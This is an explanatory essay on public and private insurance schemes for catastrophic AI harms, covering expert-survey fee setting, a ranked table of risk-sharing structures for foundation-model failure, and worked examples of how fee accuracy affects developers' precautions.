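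For disasters too large for any insurer, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power, and the government would set the fees each year from a survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts put the annual chance of a disaster above 1%, but the group had predicted only 20% would, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, honest answers earn the most if enough of the other experts are honest too.

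Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee and making independent experts the large majority. The method could also collect private knowledge without forcing developers to reveal secrets. But it rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, and those beliefs could all be wrong. It is also unclear how much a single developer could lower its fee by being careful. If the fee depended mainly on computing power, it would resemble the nuclear fee that Trout criticises. Trout would spend the revenue on safety research, with more public money going to projects that several developers support, which could lower the fee for everyone.

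Leung and colleagues compare six ways of handling the failure of a shared foundation model and rank them by when they expect each to form:

| Order | Structure | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model providers promise to cover some customer claims | Limits uncertainty about legal costs, mainly for copyright | Providers won't accept open-ended liability |
| 2 | Customers arrange a second provider | Fewer firms depend on one model | Useless if the backup exists only on paper |
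| 3 | Firms in one industry insure each other | Members keep ordinary losses and buy cover for the rest | Suits only industries whose members use AI in similar ways |
| 4 | Insurers share a reinsurance pool | Spreads one event across the market | Hard to define who belongs |
| 5 | Catastrophe bonds | Brings in investors' money | The trigger may miss the loss |
| 6 | Government backstop | Can pay when private capital runs out | Greatest moral hazard and political difficulty |

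The first two are already forming because firms can write them into contracts without a new law. Leung and colleagues expect the government to create a backstop only after a disaster forces it to, which is how American terrorism reinsurance began. CSIS wants Congress to settle the terms in advance because it expects that lawsuits over an unclear trigger would otherwise take up the scheme's first decade. Even if Congress did so, it might not be able to set a sensible fee until it had more data.

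### Is a rough price better than a free guarantee?

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while developers keep the profits, and could start a race to the bottom in AI regulation. It finds that far fewer scholars support schemes funded entirely by the state, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

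Trout replies that governments already bear this risk, because they cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster. Developers currently pay nothing for that implicit guarantee, so even a badly estimated fee might seem like an improvement.

A formal guarantee leaves taxpayers better off only if the fee exceeds the expected cost it adds. For the $5 billion loss with a 0.4% annual chance, suppose the government would step in half the time without any law. Its expected cost is then already $10 million a year, and it collects no fee. A formal guarantee raises that cost to $20 million, so taxpayers gain only if the annual fee is above $10 million. If officials underestimated the chance at 0.1% and charged $5 million, taxpayers would be worse off by $5 million a year. If the government were certain to step in anyway, any fee would help them.

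The fee also has to be close enough to the true cost to change what developers do. Suppose a developer could halve the chance of the disaster by spending $6 million a year. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the expected loss by $10 million, but if the guarantee is free, the developer has little financial reason to take it. If an accurate fee falls from $20 million to $10 million when the developer takes the precaution, the developer saves $4 million overall. If officials charge only a quarter of the true cost, the fee falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the precaution no longer pays for itself. An equally effective precaution that cost $2 million still would. An underpriced guarantee can therefore encourage cheap precautions but not expensive ones, and only if the fee falls when developers take them.

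Making developers bear the first part of a loss helps less than it appears to. If a developer must pay the first $500 million, halving a 0.4% annual chance of disaster saves it only $1 million a year on average. The developer may care much more about losing its whole business, but the managers most likely to cause a disaster are probably the ones who think it won't happen.

A government can avoid part of this problem by making the $6 million precaution a condition of the guarantee and inspecting for compliance. That doesn't require an accurate estimate of the 0.4%, but officials would have to know that the precaution works. Trout, too, sees insurance as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it.
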